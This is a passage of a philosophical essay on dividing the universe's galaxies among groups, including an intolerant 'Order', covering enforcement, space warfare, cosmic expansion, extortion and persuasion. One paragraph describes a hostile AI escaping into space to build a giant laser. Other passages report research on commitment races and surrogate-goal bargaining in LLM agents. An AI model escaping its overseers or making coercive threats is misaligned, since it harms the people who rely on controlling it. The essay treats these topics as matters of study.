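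Limits on weapons do little good without inspection, because the groups that obeyed them would be defenseless against any group that cheated. The inspectors would have to live in the share and act without waiting for instructions, because a report from a galaxy ten million light years away takes at least ten million years to arrive.

In another version of his essay, Alexander (2014) traces the Archipelago to an online game in which he had imagined a stricter limit. Each group chose the level of technology it thought best for people, and a world government with superhuman powers held the group's homeland to that level and kept everyone else out. A group that had chosen the Bronze Age could never threaten another galaxy, but it would depend entirely on the government for its defence.

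Releasing resources in stages gives the Order less to fight with while leaving it as much to lose. Suppose again that a war would leave it with everything or nothing. If it owns ten shares, an attack is worthwhile only when its chance of winning is above 1%. If it instead owns one share and expects nine more for keeping the peace, it still needs the same chance of winning, but it would have to fight with a tenth of the resources.

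This works only if the Order trusts the others to hand over the rest. If it expected them to find an excuse, it would have just one share to lose, and a chance of winning above 0.1% would be enough reason to try. The advantage also ends once the last instalment is handed over. Staging therefore gives inspectors time to learn how the Order behaves, but some distant galaxies would move out of reach during the wait.

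Forfeiture can backfire if it is too severe. If the Order lost all ten shares for any breach, its leaders would have nothing left to lose by fighting once they had committed a small one. Penalties that rise with the offence, like the graded pressure Rawls recommends, avoid this. The people who judge a breach should also gain nothing from their verdict, so forfeited galaxies should not go to the accusers.

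Rawls's rules for war suggest a further limit on forfeiture. He blames an outlaw state's wars on its leaders and officials, not on its civilians, who often know little and hear mostly propaganda. Each member of the Order had an equal claim to part of its shares, and most would have had no say in breaking the terms. Enforcers could remove the leaders and hold the galaxies in trust for the residents.

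Applying the same terms to everyone would be simplest. Nobody would have to decide which doctrines are intolerant, and groups would gain nothing by hiding their beliefs. But someone would have to inspect a thousand shares instead of the Order's ten, and peaceful groups would have to put up with inspectors they had done nothing to deserve. These burdens seem reasonable, since a group that is peaceful today might not be in a million years.

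### Who enforces the terms

All these terms require someone who can force an unwilling owner to comply, and anyone strong enough to do that could also rob or rule the owners. Alexander recognises this problem when discussing Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted a single ruler to end the war of all against all. Alexander writes that a king who can crush any troublemaker prevents war but creates a danger of tyranny instead.

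His own essay mostly assumes this danger away by making UniGov honest and the communities proud to belong to it. In the role-playing game, he gave himself absolute power while another player won election as the "democratic figurehead". The essay *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* objects that his magician simply supplies a government that solves every problem that arises.

A more sympathetic essay, *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, stresses that UniGov has the very narrow task of protecting the right to leave. A narrow mandate would make it easier for owners to see when the enforcer had exceeded it. But in Alexander's essay, UniGov also polices pollution, regulates child-rearing and collects taxes. He warns there that once a government may act against indirect harms, people will describe whatever they dislike as a harm. UniGov's power to stop one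 community from harming another could grow in the same way. Anyone who captured UniGov would also gain its power to destroy a city for "the slightest amount of coercion".

In the online discussion of the fanaticism study, one reader blamed atrocities such as the Mongol conquests on imbalances of power. One of the authors replied that costly wars are more likely when many actors have similar power, citing the period from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was dominant and wars between states were rare. The reader answered that a powerful body's values can always drift, so people are safe only if power is spread out. Twenty-five years is very little evidence for an arrangement that might have to last billions of years, and over that time the reader's worry seems more serious.

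Rawls opposes a world government because he thinks, like Kant, that it would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. He prefers a loose confederation whose members agree on a common policy towards outlaw states and carry it out themselves. No central army could then turn on them, but each member might leave the fighting to the others.

A compromise is possible because an enforcer needs to be stronger than any one owner but can be weaker than all of them together. Suppose military strength is proportional to resources, and the owners give an enforcer the output of twenty of the thousand shares. The enforcer would be twice as strong as the Order. If someone captured it, the owners would still have the output of 980 shares to resist with, although they would have to act together before it defeated them one at a time.

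The compromise fails if one group holds too many shares. If trade left a single group with 400 shares, the others would have to give the enforcer more than 400 of their 600, and they would then be too weak to resist the enforcer. If each group were capped at fifty shares, an enforcer with sixty could overpower any one group, but perhaps not an alliance. A cap would therefore protect people from the enforcer as well as from the Order.

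These calculations assume that an attacker needs only slightly more strength than a defender. If a prepared owner could hold out against fifty times its own strength, an enforcer twice as strong as the Order could not punish the Order. Its neighbours would then have little reason to fear invasion, but nobody could rescue the people living under the Order.

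## Whether distance and defence can keep shares apart

If owners could easily defend their shares, the Order's creed would matter much less. The Order might still want to rule everyone, but it would have no way to do so, and Rawls's security condition would not be met. Anyone who wants to exclude the Order on safety grounds has to show that attackers could win, or that a share could endanger others in a way no border can stop.

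A situation is *defence-dominant* when attacking takes far more resources than defending. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill notes that defence-dominant periods have always ended on Earth. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until someone found a way to beat them. He thinks space could be different, because a civilisation that had already invented everything would have no new weapons to discover. If star systems were hard to capture at that point, their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

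### A war between two galaxies

In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out who would win such a war. Wiblin presented the argument in 2026 for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good. The war is between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. Each side uses all the energy of its galaxy and has perfected its technology, and nothing travels faster than light.

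The attackers' first weapon is a set of lasers, powered by collectors around billions of stars and all fired at one target. Wiblin puts their combined power at 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The defenders would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attackers see their target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can't re-aim it on the way, so they have to predict where the target will be. They can do this for a star, and so hit the planets and machinery around it, but not for a habitat that fires its engines at random.

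The second weapon is a projectile travelling at perhaps 90% of the speed of light. It can carry sensors and small engines to correct its course as it approaches. But it is slower than light, so defenders who saw the launch would have about a quarter of a million years to get ready. A laser that boiled some material off its surface would push it slightly off course and into empty space, so they wouldn't need to destroy it.

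The third is an invasion fleet, which has to stop when it arrives. It must carry fuel for braking, and burn more fuel at the start to accelerate it. While the fleet brakes, its exhaust points at the defenders for thousands of years. The ships that survive then face a whole galaxy's industry, with their own supplies millions of years away.

Millidge advises defenders to move away from their stars. They could extract the stars' hydrogen and share it among billions of habitats that keep changing their orbits. They should also watch the space around their galaxy, hunt down any enemy machines that get through, and keep some weapons hidden to strike back. Attackers would then use far more resources on the war than they could gain by winning it. Wiblin concludes that the universe would probably stay divided, with each galaxy belonging to whoever settled it first.

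### Mistakes in the physics

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections to Millidge's essay. The most important concerns how much a laser beam spreads. Light of wavelength *λ* from an emitter of width *D* makes a spot at distance *L* whose radius is about

*r* = 1.22 *λL* / *D*

Millidge thought that emitters thousands of kilometres wide could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across in another galaxy. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, the critique's formula gives an emitter width of about 10¹¹ metres, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique states a width of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which does not follow from that formula.

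Millidge was therefore wrong by a factor of at least ten thousand, but this changes less than one might expect. People who can surround stars with collectors already build on that scale. Even emitters 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot about 30 million kilometres in radius, and at 10³⁵ watts the part of the beam that hit the Earth would break it up within a day. The defenders' main protection is that attackers don't know where a moving habitat will be, and this does not depend on the size of the emitter.

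The critique also doubts that deflecting a projectile takes little energy, estimating that pushing aside a billion-kilogram projectile at close range would take about 10²⁰ joules. But accelerating the same projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes at least 10²⁶ joules, so the attackers would still use about a million times as much energy as the defenders.

Some of the other objections favour attackers. A fleet could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between galaxies, although the sail would glow. Millidge suggested sheltering behind black holes, but their gravity could focus a beam of light on the shelter. Scattered habitats also give off as much waste heat as crowded ones, so they are not as well hidden as they seem. According to the critique, defenders would still probably win, because attackers would have out-of-date information and need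 more energy.

Its objection most relevant to a partition is that Millidge assumed two equal sides. An owner who can hold out against a neighbour with fifty times its resources is still not safe from one with a hundred times, and trade could produce such neighbours. Nobody has a good estimate of how large an advantage a defender can withstand. If it were about fifty to one, a cap of fifty shares per group would keep any single group from overpowering the owner of even one share.

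### Attackers who would fight at a loss

Wiblin makes an exception for attackers who value another civilisation's destruction for its own sake. They might keep up a bombardment for millions of years even though it gained them nothing. This is a large exception for intolerant doctrines, which people fear precisely because their followers might fight even when it leaves them worse off.

Defence in space protects people better from conquest than from mass killing. The Order wants to rule its neighbours, so it needs them alive and would have to land among them, and an invasion fleet is the weakest of the three weapons. A doctrine whose followers wanted unbelievers dead could fire beams and projectiles from home. Defenders who had scattered would probably survive as a civilisation, but many of them could die.

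It also protects some ways of life better than others. Many of the people whom *Stratified Utopia* would settle near Earth would presumably like to live on planets, which are the easiest targets in Millidge's war. To be safe from a hostile neighbour, they would have to move into wandering habitats, and would lose the life they had chosen even if nobody ever fired at them.

Millidge expects the defenders' advantage to shrink when rivals share a galaxy, because an attacker's information is then at most about a hundred thousand years old, and often much more recent. Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, was more pessimistic about war at short range. He argued that in a cold war fought with asteroids, planets could face surprise attacks from many directions, fortifications would not help, and the victims might never learn who attacked them. Both think planets are very vulnerable, and they differ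 mainly because Millidge considers defenders who have had time to leave their planets.

### Cosmic expansion as a seal

Some shares will eventually lose all contact with one another, whatever their owners do. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an increasing rate. Light that leaves the Earth today can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord counts about 20 billion of them, or two for each of ten billion people, far fewer than MacAskill's thousand. About three more pass out of reach every year.

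The same limit applies between any two settlements. Suppose two groups leave the Earth in opposite directions at almost the speed of light, and each settles a galaxy that is now *d* billion light years away. When they arrive, the distance light can still cover, measured on today's map, has shrunk to 16.5 − *d* billion light years, while the distance between them is 2*d* billion. They can never affect each other again if 2*d* is greater than 16.5 − *d*, that is, if *d* is more than 5.5. About 96% of the galaxies within reach are farther away than that.

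Neighbouring groups of galaxies take much longer to become isolated from each other. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and some fifty smaller galaxies together in the Local Group. Ord calculates that nothing leaving the Local Group after about 150 billion years will be able to reach another group, and that other groups will become isolated at around the same time. A fleet travelling at 2% of the speed of light would have to leave within about 80 billion years to reach another group.

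| Location of two shares | When they lose contact |
|---|---|
| Opposite directions from Earth, each more than 5.5 billion light years away | Before fast settlers arrive |
| Neighbouring groups of galaxies | After about 150 billion years |
| Different galaxies in one group or cluster | Never |
| Different parts of one galaxy | Never |

Ord calls the time before this separation the era of connection, when war or ideology in one place could spread to others. In the era of isolation that follows, a disaster in one group of galaxies can't reach the rest, and he suggests each settlement could then have much more liberty in how it is run. This is close to Rawls's reasoning, except that physics provides the security instead of strong institutions. The era of isolation will also be far longer, since some stars will burn for trillions of years. But the era of connection will still last more than ten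 times the present age of the universe, which leaves ample time for a war before the galaxies separate.

Shares inside one galaxy group never separate, and instead move closer together. The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by the time the Local Group is isolated, and its smaller galaxies will have joined them by about 450 billion years from now. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's division, the utilitarians who owned Andromeda would therefore always be neighbours of the common-sense majority in the Milky Way, and the two would later live in the same galaxy. Giving the whole Local Group to one side would avoid this. The same applies to larger clusters such as Virgo, which has about a thousand galaxies, because expansion would never separate the parties that divided it.

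Cosmic expansion would also break up the shares. By Ord's count, the Order's ten shares out of a thousand would contain about 200 million galaxies. If these formed groups the size of the Local Group, they would end up as more than three million isolated groups with no way to communicate with each other, and the Order could no longer govern even its own members as one people.

All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Ord says the results would be roughly similar if it varied somewhat, as long as the expansion kept accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, distant galaxies could remain within reach forever.

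Evidence from 2026 makes it less certain that the expansion of the universe will separate distant shares. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported new signs that dark energy changes over time. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of a twenty-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory either. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe collapse. But Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that the acceleration continues for now. People drawing up a partition could reasonably hope that distant shares will one day be separated this way, but they would be unwise to give up any other protection because of it.

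### Disasters that could start in any share

Defences that could stop any army might still fail against some disasters. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists events that could start in one place and destroy a civilisation of any size. One is *vacuum decay*. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event might shift a small region into a more stable state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Another is a machine that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds and sends them to attack inhabited planets. A third is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

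Stone roughly guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being possible, and that it would certainly end a galactic civilisation if it happened. Stone considers self-replicating machines certainly possible, with a 75% chance of being that destructive. Strange matter is given a 20% chance of being possible and, if it is, an 80% chance of being that destructive.

Self-replicating machines are one kind of invasion that Millidge's defenders would watch for. Stone argued in 2025 that such a machine could redesign itself to beat any defence, but admitted that most people who had discussed it with Stone disagreed. Stone now thinks physics probably favours defenders.

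Vacuum decay is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows how to stop it and nobody would see it coming. Moving away would not be enough either, since only the expansion of space can put a share permanently out of reach. In the online discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one reader hoped that probes flying apart at almost twice the speed of light would be safe from each other's disasters, but another pointed out that speeds don't add up in this way. Two probes that leave in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light move apart, as measured from either one, at only about 94% of it, so a disaster travelling at light speed could still cross from one to the other.

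Stone's main argument is that small risks add up when there are many settlements and a lot of time. If each share has a chance *p* of starting a disaster in any century, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of shares multiplied by the number of centuries. Take 1,000 shares, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per century. Over 100 centuries *n* is 100,000, and the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Over 1,000 centuries it is more than 99.99%.

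These figures are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk never falls. If the risk halved every century as people learned to prevent such disasters, the chance of one ever happening would be only about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the disaster is possible. If the laws of physics rule out vacuum decay, no share could cause it, however recklessly it was run. Stone guesses that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible, which would lower the 63% to about 32%.

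A disaster in one share would not immediately destroy the others. It would take billions of years to reach a share billions of light years away, and it would never reach the most distant ones. For shares in the same galaxy, the delay would be at most about a hundred thousand years.

One reader thought the risk could fall to zero, because people would create a superintelligence long before they spread to other stars, and it would control everything that happened in settled space. Stone replied that the first ships might leave before the superintelligence existed, and that their passengers might later refuse to let an AI govern them.

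### How much intolerance adds

Tolerant shares count in this calculation as much as intolerant ones. The Order has only ten of the thousand shares, so its contribution to the total risk depends on how much more dangerous it is than everyone else. The table keeps every other share's risk at 1 in 100,000 per century.

| The Order's ten shares | Chance of a disaster somewhere within 100 centuries |
|---|---|
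| Left empty | 62.8% |
| As risky as other shares | 63.2% |
| 10 times as risky | 66.4% |
| 100 times as risky | 86.3% |

If the Order is no more dangerous than its neighbours, excluding it achieves almost nothing, and giving its shares to someone else achieves nothing. Exclusion makes a large difference only when the Order is about a hundred times as risky as they are.

There is no strong reason to think the Order would be more likely than others to destroy the universe. A group that wants to rule everyone has as much to lose from such a disaster as anyone else. Some fanatics might prefer universal destruction to a world with unbelievers, but the Order has shown no sign of this. Accidents depend more on how careful people are than on what they believe, and a tolerant society that loved bold physics experiments might cause one sooner than a stagnant theocracy. Someone who could start a disaster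 might also threaten to do so unless others made concessions.

Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately starting such a disaster is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Compassionate people with no desire to rule anyone could have that wish. If the Order tortured vast numbers of beings in its galaxies, it could endanger everyone without planning any attack, because somebody elsewhere might decide that destroying everything was the only way to stop the torture. This gives selfish owners a reason to support the ban on extreme suffering that Althaus and colleagues propose.

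Excluding a few groups would not make the long run safe. For 1,000 shares to have a 90% chance of getting through a billion years without a disaster, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 100 billion per century. No test of doctrine could guarantee that. Stone instead proposes a system of government that would spread with the settlers or ahead of them, see and stop every dangerous activity, and be impossible to overthrow. Stone admits that this sounds very authoritarian. It would be much more powerful than UniGov, and anyone who captured it could never be removed. Whether the risk justifies it depends mostly on whether something like vacuum decay is possible, so it would be better to settle the physics first.

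### Before the shares are apart

The protections described so far all take time to develop. On the day of the division, the Order and its rivals would probably still live on or near the Earth, without scattered habitats or great distances to protect them. Wiblin describes humanity now as "maximally vulnerable", because it lives on one planet whose orbit is predictable for billions of years. He was thinking of attack by aliens, which he considers very unlikely in the next thousand years, but rival human groups are much closer.

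An early lead in space could be decisive. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a hostile AI that escapes into space while the AIs defending the Earth stay behind, perhaps because their operators have no mandate to go further. The hostile AI could use what it found there to build a giant laser. A human group could do the same. Its rivals might destroy the laser before it was finished, but only if they noticed it in time. The side that strikes first has the advantage in such a contest, the opposite of what Millidge expects between mature galaxies.

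The race for territory could also begin suddenly. MacAskill thinks large-scale settlement might become possible soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. Sending small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every galaxy within reach, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. The Order could launch such a fleet in secret, with each spacecraft carrying an AI and tiny robots that would build an industry on arrival.

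Strong defences would then make things worse, because they protect thieves as well as rightful owners. Wiblin expects a settlement phase of a few million years to determine who holds almost everything afterwards. If the Order reached other people's galaxies first and fortified them, the owners might never get them back.

But a faster fleet can overcome a head start. If the Order's fleet left for Andromeda at 99% of the speed of light, a rival fleet travelling at 99.9% could leave more than 20,000 years later and get there first. The Order would be sure of winning only if nobody could build faster ships, or if nobody noticed the launch.

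People also don't need to hurry. Ord estimates that waiting a million years would mean losing only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. That leaves ample time to agree on a division and set up inspections before anyone departs. Stone would prefer that nobody leave for another star until a system for preventing galactic disasters is ready. The hard part is getting everyone to wait, since a group that broke the agreement could gain a great deal.

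The other groups therefore have the best case for restricting what the Order does in the early period. The same case applies to every group, because a secret fleet is just as dangerous when its builders profess tolerance. A ban on unauthorised launches and large space weapons would take away no one's share, and it would be far easier to enforce now than later. Inspectors could reach any launch site on Earth within a day or so, but they would need at least 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda once the Order had settled there.

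## Harm that crosses a border without an attack

Even if nobody could invade anyone, the Order could affect people in other galaxies. It could threaten to do something they would hate, try to convert them, or simply live in a way that appals them.

### Extortion

*Extortion* is a threat to do something others hate unless they make concessions. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in their August 2025 essay for Forethought. Bob cares deeply about cruelty to animals, and Alice is indifferent to it. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless he hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. The animals may suffer if he refuses, and he loses the resources if he agrees, so either way he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

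Ord's *Moral Trade*, by contrast, describes exchanges between people with different moral views that both sides think improve the world. Suppose the Order kept animals in cruel conditions and offered to stop for a fee. This would be moral trade if it had built the farms because they were the cheapest way to feed its people, but extortion if it had built them in order to be paid for closing them. The two can be hard to tell apart, because the farms would look the same from another galaxy in either case.

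A sealed share gives an extortionist like Alice the matter, energy and freedom from interference she needs to carry out such threats. Only her message has to cross the border, so defences against a fleet don't protect Bob. She could instead threaten to destroy something he loves, or to stop producing something he values. In a note to the version in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say these threats worry them less, because Alice can usually get more leverage with the same resources by threatening to cause harm.

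Distance slows extortion. A demand sent from the Milky Way takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the reply takes just as long. Once cosmic expansion has permanently separated two shares, no message can pass between them. Extortion is therefore easiest between close neighbours, or before the groups leave for their shares.

### How much leverage ten shares would give

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about threats being carried out, even on a small scale, because many moral views weigh bads more heavily than goods. Some people think suffering matters more than happiness. Others think there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad. Some bads may also take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them.

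Suppose the Order's neighbours value each well-used share at 1 and each share devoted to extreme cruelty at −*w*, where *w* measures how heavily they weigh bad outcomes. They value the Order's ordinary way of life at 0, so the thousand shares are worth 990 to them before any threat. If the Order carries out its threat with *k* of its ten shares, the total is 990 − *kw*.

| Shares the Order devotes to cruelty | Total if *w* = 1 | Total if *w* = 10 | Total if *w* = 100 |
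|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| 1 | 989 | 980 | 890 |
| 10 | 980 | 890 | −10 |

The bottom row matches an example in Forethought's notes. If people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, a classical utilitarian, who weighs bads and goods equally, loses only two percentage points of the best possible future's value. Someone who weighs bads a hundred times as heavily would prefer no future at all.

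The Order could use these losses to bargain. Neighbours for whom *w* is 100 would consider ten shares of cruelty worse than losing all 990 of their own. In principle, a group with 1% of the universe could demand nearly everything else from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

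A cruel owner could do as much damage without demanding anything. In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he was once attracted to equal shares because, with so many owners, someone would almost certainly create something excellent. But if value has an upper limit and no lower one, a single sadist among eight billion owners would probably make the whole outcome negative.

If the neighbours refuse to pay, they keep everything they own and the animals suffer. Extortion could still endanger the neighbours, because the Order wants everyone to live under its rule and might demand obedience rather than galaxies. For example, it could promise to spare the animals if its neighbours banned every other religion. If they gave in, they would lose their free institutions without being invaded. A credible threat of this kind seems to meet Rawls's security condition, which protects free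 institutions as well as physical safety.

### Why fanatics are bad people to pay

Althaus and colleagues think fanatics gain bargaining power because people believe their threats. A hateful zealot who threatens to start a world war is more convincing than a friendly prime minister who makes the same threat.

But someone who gives in to an extortionist gets a promise in return, and fanatics' promises are harder to believe. Suppose the Order demands 20 shares and threatens to devote one of its own to cruelty, which its neighbours would count as a loss of 100. If they think the Order is merely calculating, they might put the chance of cruelty at 50% if they refuse and 5% if they give in. They would then lose 50 on average by refusing and 25 by giving in (the 20 shares plus an expected loss of 5), so they should hand over the shares.

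If they think the Order is fanatical, they might put the chances at 90% and 80%, because fanatics may believe their victims deserve to suffer. They would lose 90 by refusing and 100 by giving in, so they should refuse, even though the cruelty will probably follow. In this example, fanatics get less out of extortion than calculating people do but are more likely to carry out the threat.

Distrust can also prevent a bargain that would have required only a small concession. Althaus and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon on the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to promise believably that he would stop there may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

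Nobody knows whether the Order is fanatical, and these percentages are invented. Its neighbours would have to guess the real ones, and a wrong guess could do great harm.

### Refusal, decoys and contracts

If everyone knew that the neighbours would never give in, a calculating Order would have no reason to threaten them, because carrying out the threat would use up a share and gain it nothing. But this works only if the Order believes they will refuse and every owner does refuse, since one who gave in would encourage it to threaten the others. Refusal also would not deter people who want to commit the cruelty for its own sake.

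It can even fail against people who started out with no such wish. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that someone who only wanted more wealth might change their own values so that they liked suffering. Their threat to create suffering unless someone made a deal with them would then be real. If the change was irreversible and the other side never dealt with blackmailers, the suffering would happen. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a more general form of the problem. Powerful AIs that can bind themselves to a policy may find it easier to cooperate, but they may also commit to demands that cannot all be met.

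Bargaining will sometimes fail, so another approach is to try to make failure harmless. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggested giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal as a decoy for threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, illustrate this with a businessman whose AI negotiates for him. A rival could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. But if his AI cares just as much about stopping her from burning $100, she can threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the AI refuses, she wastes her money and he is unharmed.

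Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly decoy. They wanted the models to react to both in the same way. Training a model on examples worked much better than telling it to adopt the extra goal. A three-step method did about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. In this method, the model checks for a decoy threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original.

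The Order's neighbours could have their negotiators treat the destruction of an uninhabited star as just as bad as a share full of cruelty, so that the Order might threaten the star instead. The Order would have to believe that they cared equally about both, and even then it would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the negotiators slightly less likely to give in to the threat of cruelty. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side may know exactly how attractive the two threats are to the other. A decoy also doesn't protect the neighbours' resources, and fanatics who want their victims to suffer would have no interest in destroying an empty star.

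Unbreakable contracts, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make possible, would let others trust fanatics' promises. Once the Order had accepted a deal, it could not demand more. But it could also use such a contract to commit itself to carrying out a threat. Contracts would therefore help most if every owner promised before the division never to practise extortion.

Such a contract would have to define extortion. According to Forethought's notes, most legal systems punish some threats and have rules about agreements signed under duress. But Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that it may be very hard to define the threats that matter objectively. That inference is fairly weak, since lawmakers have never had to consider threats on this scale. It may also be easier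 to prohibit the act than the threat. If an enforcer could reliably stop extreme cruelty in every share, nobody could extort anything by threatening it.

### Preaching across the border

The Order might instead send sermons to its neighbours. Rawls would allow this except in a constitutional crisis, and Popper would allow it unless the preaching became incitement.

Peaceful conversion could still end free government in a neighbouring share. If most people there joined the Order's faith, they might vote to outlaw every other religion, and the minority would be no freer than under an occupying army. But the harm would come from the new law, which the share's own constitution should prevent. If the local believers came close to abolishing equal liberty, other citizens could restrict them. The Order's success in persuading people there would not justify taking away its galaxies.

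How far a faith spreads also depends on how many people leave it. Suppose that every century 1% of outsiders join the Order's faith and 9% of believers give it up. Believers will level off at 10% of the population. If nobody leaves, half of all outsiders will join within about 6,900 years at the same conversion rate, and nearly everyone will eventually.

The neighbours can protect people's right to leave a faith within their own shares, but the Order may deny that right at home. It could then broadcast to everyone else while keeping its own residents from hearing a reply. One remedy would be to let a group broadcast to other shares only if its own residents may receive broadcasts from them. This rule would treat all doctrines alike, and the Order could still keep its borders closed if it stopped preaching abroad.

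Incitement is different from expressing an opinion. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A sermon that has travelled for a million years is more like the printed opinion. An order telling converts to seize their government would be incitement however far it had travelled.

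### Messages that people cannot resist

The case for free preaching depends on listeners being able to think about what they hear and reject it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, suggest that some ideas might be so potent that most people who merely considered them would adopt them. Such ideas might also discourage people from ever changing their minds again. Althaus and colleagues speculate that AI could win people over by offering each a personalised version of an extreme ideology.

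If the Order had messages like these, hearing one would be more like taking a drug than listening to an argument. Its neighbours could reasonably see the broadcasts as dangerous, since their institutions depend on citizens who can form and revise their own opinions. But nobody has shown that irresistible messages are possible, and people often suspect manipulation when others reach conclusions they dislike.

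Persuasive power alone is a poor test. Althaus and colleagues think GPT-4 was able to weaken belief in conspiracy theories partly because it had enough information about the theories to give convincing counter-arguments. Nobody should ban a persuader for explaining things well. Better tests are whether the message deceives people and whether those who accept it can still consider objections and change their minds later.

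Residents could have their own AI systems check broadcasts for manipulation and block the dangerous ones, and could refuse to run any program that came with a broadcast. Ideally each person would choose their own filter, because a government that chose for everyone could also block honest criticism, and would then be treating its citizens much as the Order might treat its own. Filters would take nothing from the Order, so highly persuasive AI adds little to the case for refusing anyone a share, though it does strengthen the case for controlling certain messages, whoever sends them.

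### Offence and victims

Some outsiders would be distressed just to know how the Order lived. Mill discussed a similar case, a mostly Muslim country that forbids everyone to eat pork. He accepted that the majority's disgust was sincere but denied that it justified the ban. He thought a person's feeling for their own opinion deserves more weight than another person's offence at it, just as an owner's wish to keep a purse deserves more weight than a thief's wish to take it.

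The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between *personal* preferences, about what people want for themselves, and *external* preferences, about what others should have. If a government counts external preferences when it adds up everyone's satisfaction, how well someone fares will depend partly on how much other people approve of them. Dworkin thought this counted some people twice. Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, disagreed and argued that a government that ignores a person's external preferences fails to count that person fully.

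Even if Hart was right about double counting, counting offence would have alarming results. Outsiders outnumber the Order's members by 99 to 1. If each outsider disliked the Order's way of life just over a ninety-ninth as much as each member valued it, the total offence would outweigh everything the members gained. Offence could outweigh the gains of any other group of that size in the same way, including monks who wanted only a quiet planet. People who hoped to suppress a doctrine would also have a reason to cultivate their outrage.

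Offence therefore doesn't meet Rawls's security condition. Outsiders who hate the Order's rituals are still safe and can worship and govern themselves as before. If they attacked the Order out of disgust, they would be the ones threatening its security.

However, some practices have victims, so it would be wrong to dismiss every outside objection as mere offence. In Dworkin's terms, an outsider's wish that the Order would stop torturing prisoners is an external preference, but a prisoner's wish not to be tortured is a personal one. People can disregard the outsider's distress entirely and still give full weight to the prisoner's suffering.

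One way to separate the two is to imagine that no outsider ever found out. Nobody would be offended by a blasphemous ceremony the Order held in secret, so there would be nothing to object to, but people it tortured in secret would suffer just as much. The reason to stop the torture is that it harms the prisoners, and that reason would hold even if the Order could never endanger another share.

Mill strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy, but he opposed a proposal to send an expedition against the Mormons, who had moved to a remote territory to live by their own rules. He thought outsiders should leave them alone as long as they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave, and as long as the people who suffered under their laws did not ask for help. He accepted that outsiders could still send missionaries to argue against polygamy.

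A sealed share might fail these conditions. If the Order blocked both travel and messages, its members could neither leave nor ask for help, so their silence would not show that they were content. Animals could not ask for help in any case. Mill's argument for leaving a remote community alone is therefore much weaker for a sealed one.

People will sometimes disagree about whether there are any victims. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain, and that this might still be wrong. If the Order ran its galaxies with such servants, asking them would not settle whether they were victims, because the Order would have designed them to say they were happy.

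## How intolerant groups change when they have their own territory

The Order might hold its galaxies for billions of years, and its members' beliefs could change a great deal in that time. Rawls expected an intolerant sect to soften under free institutions. Its neighbours have good reason to be patient if the Order would also soften in a territory of its own, but if it would grow more intolerant there, waiting only gives it time to prepare.

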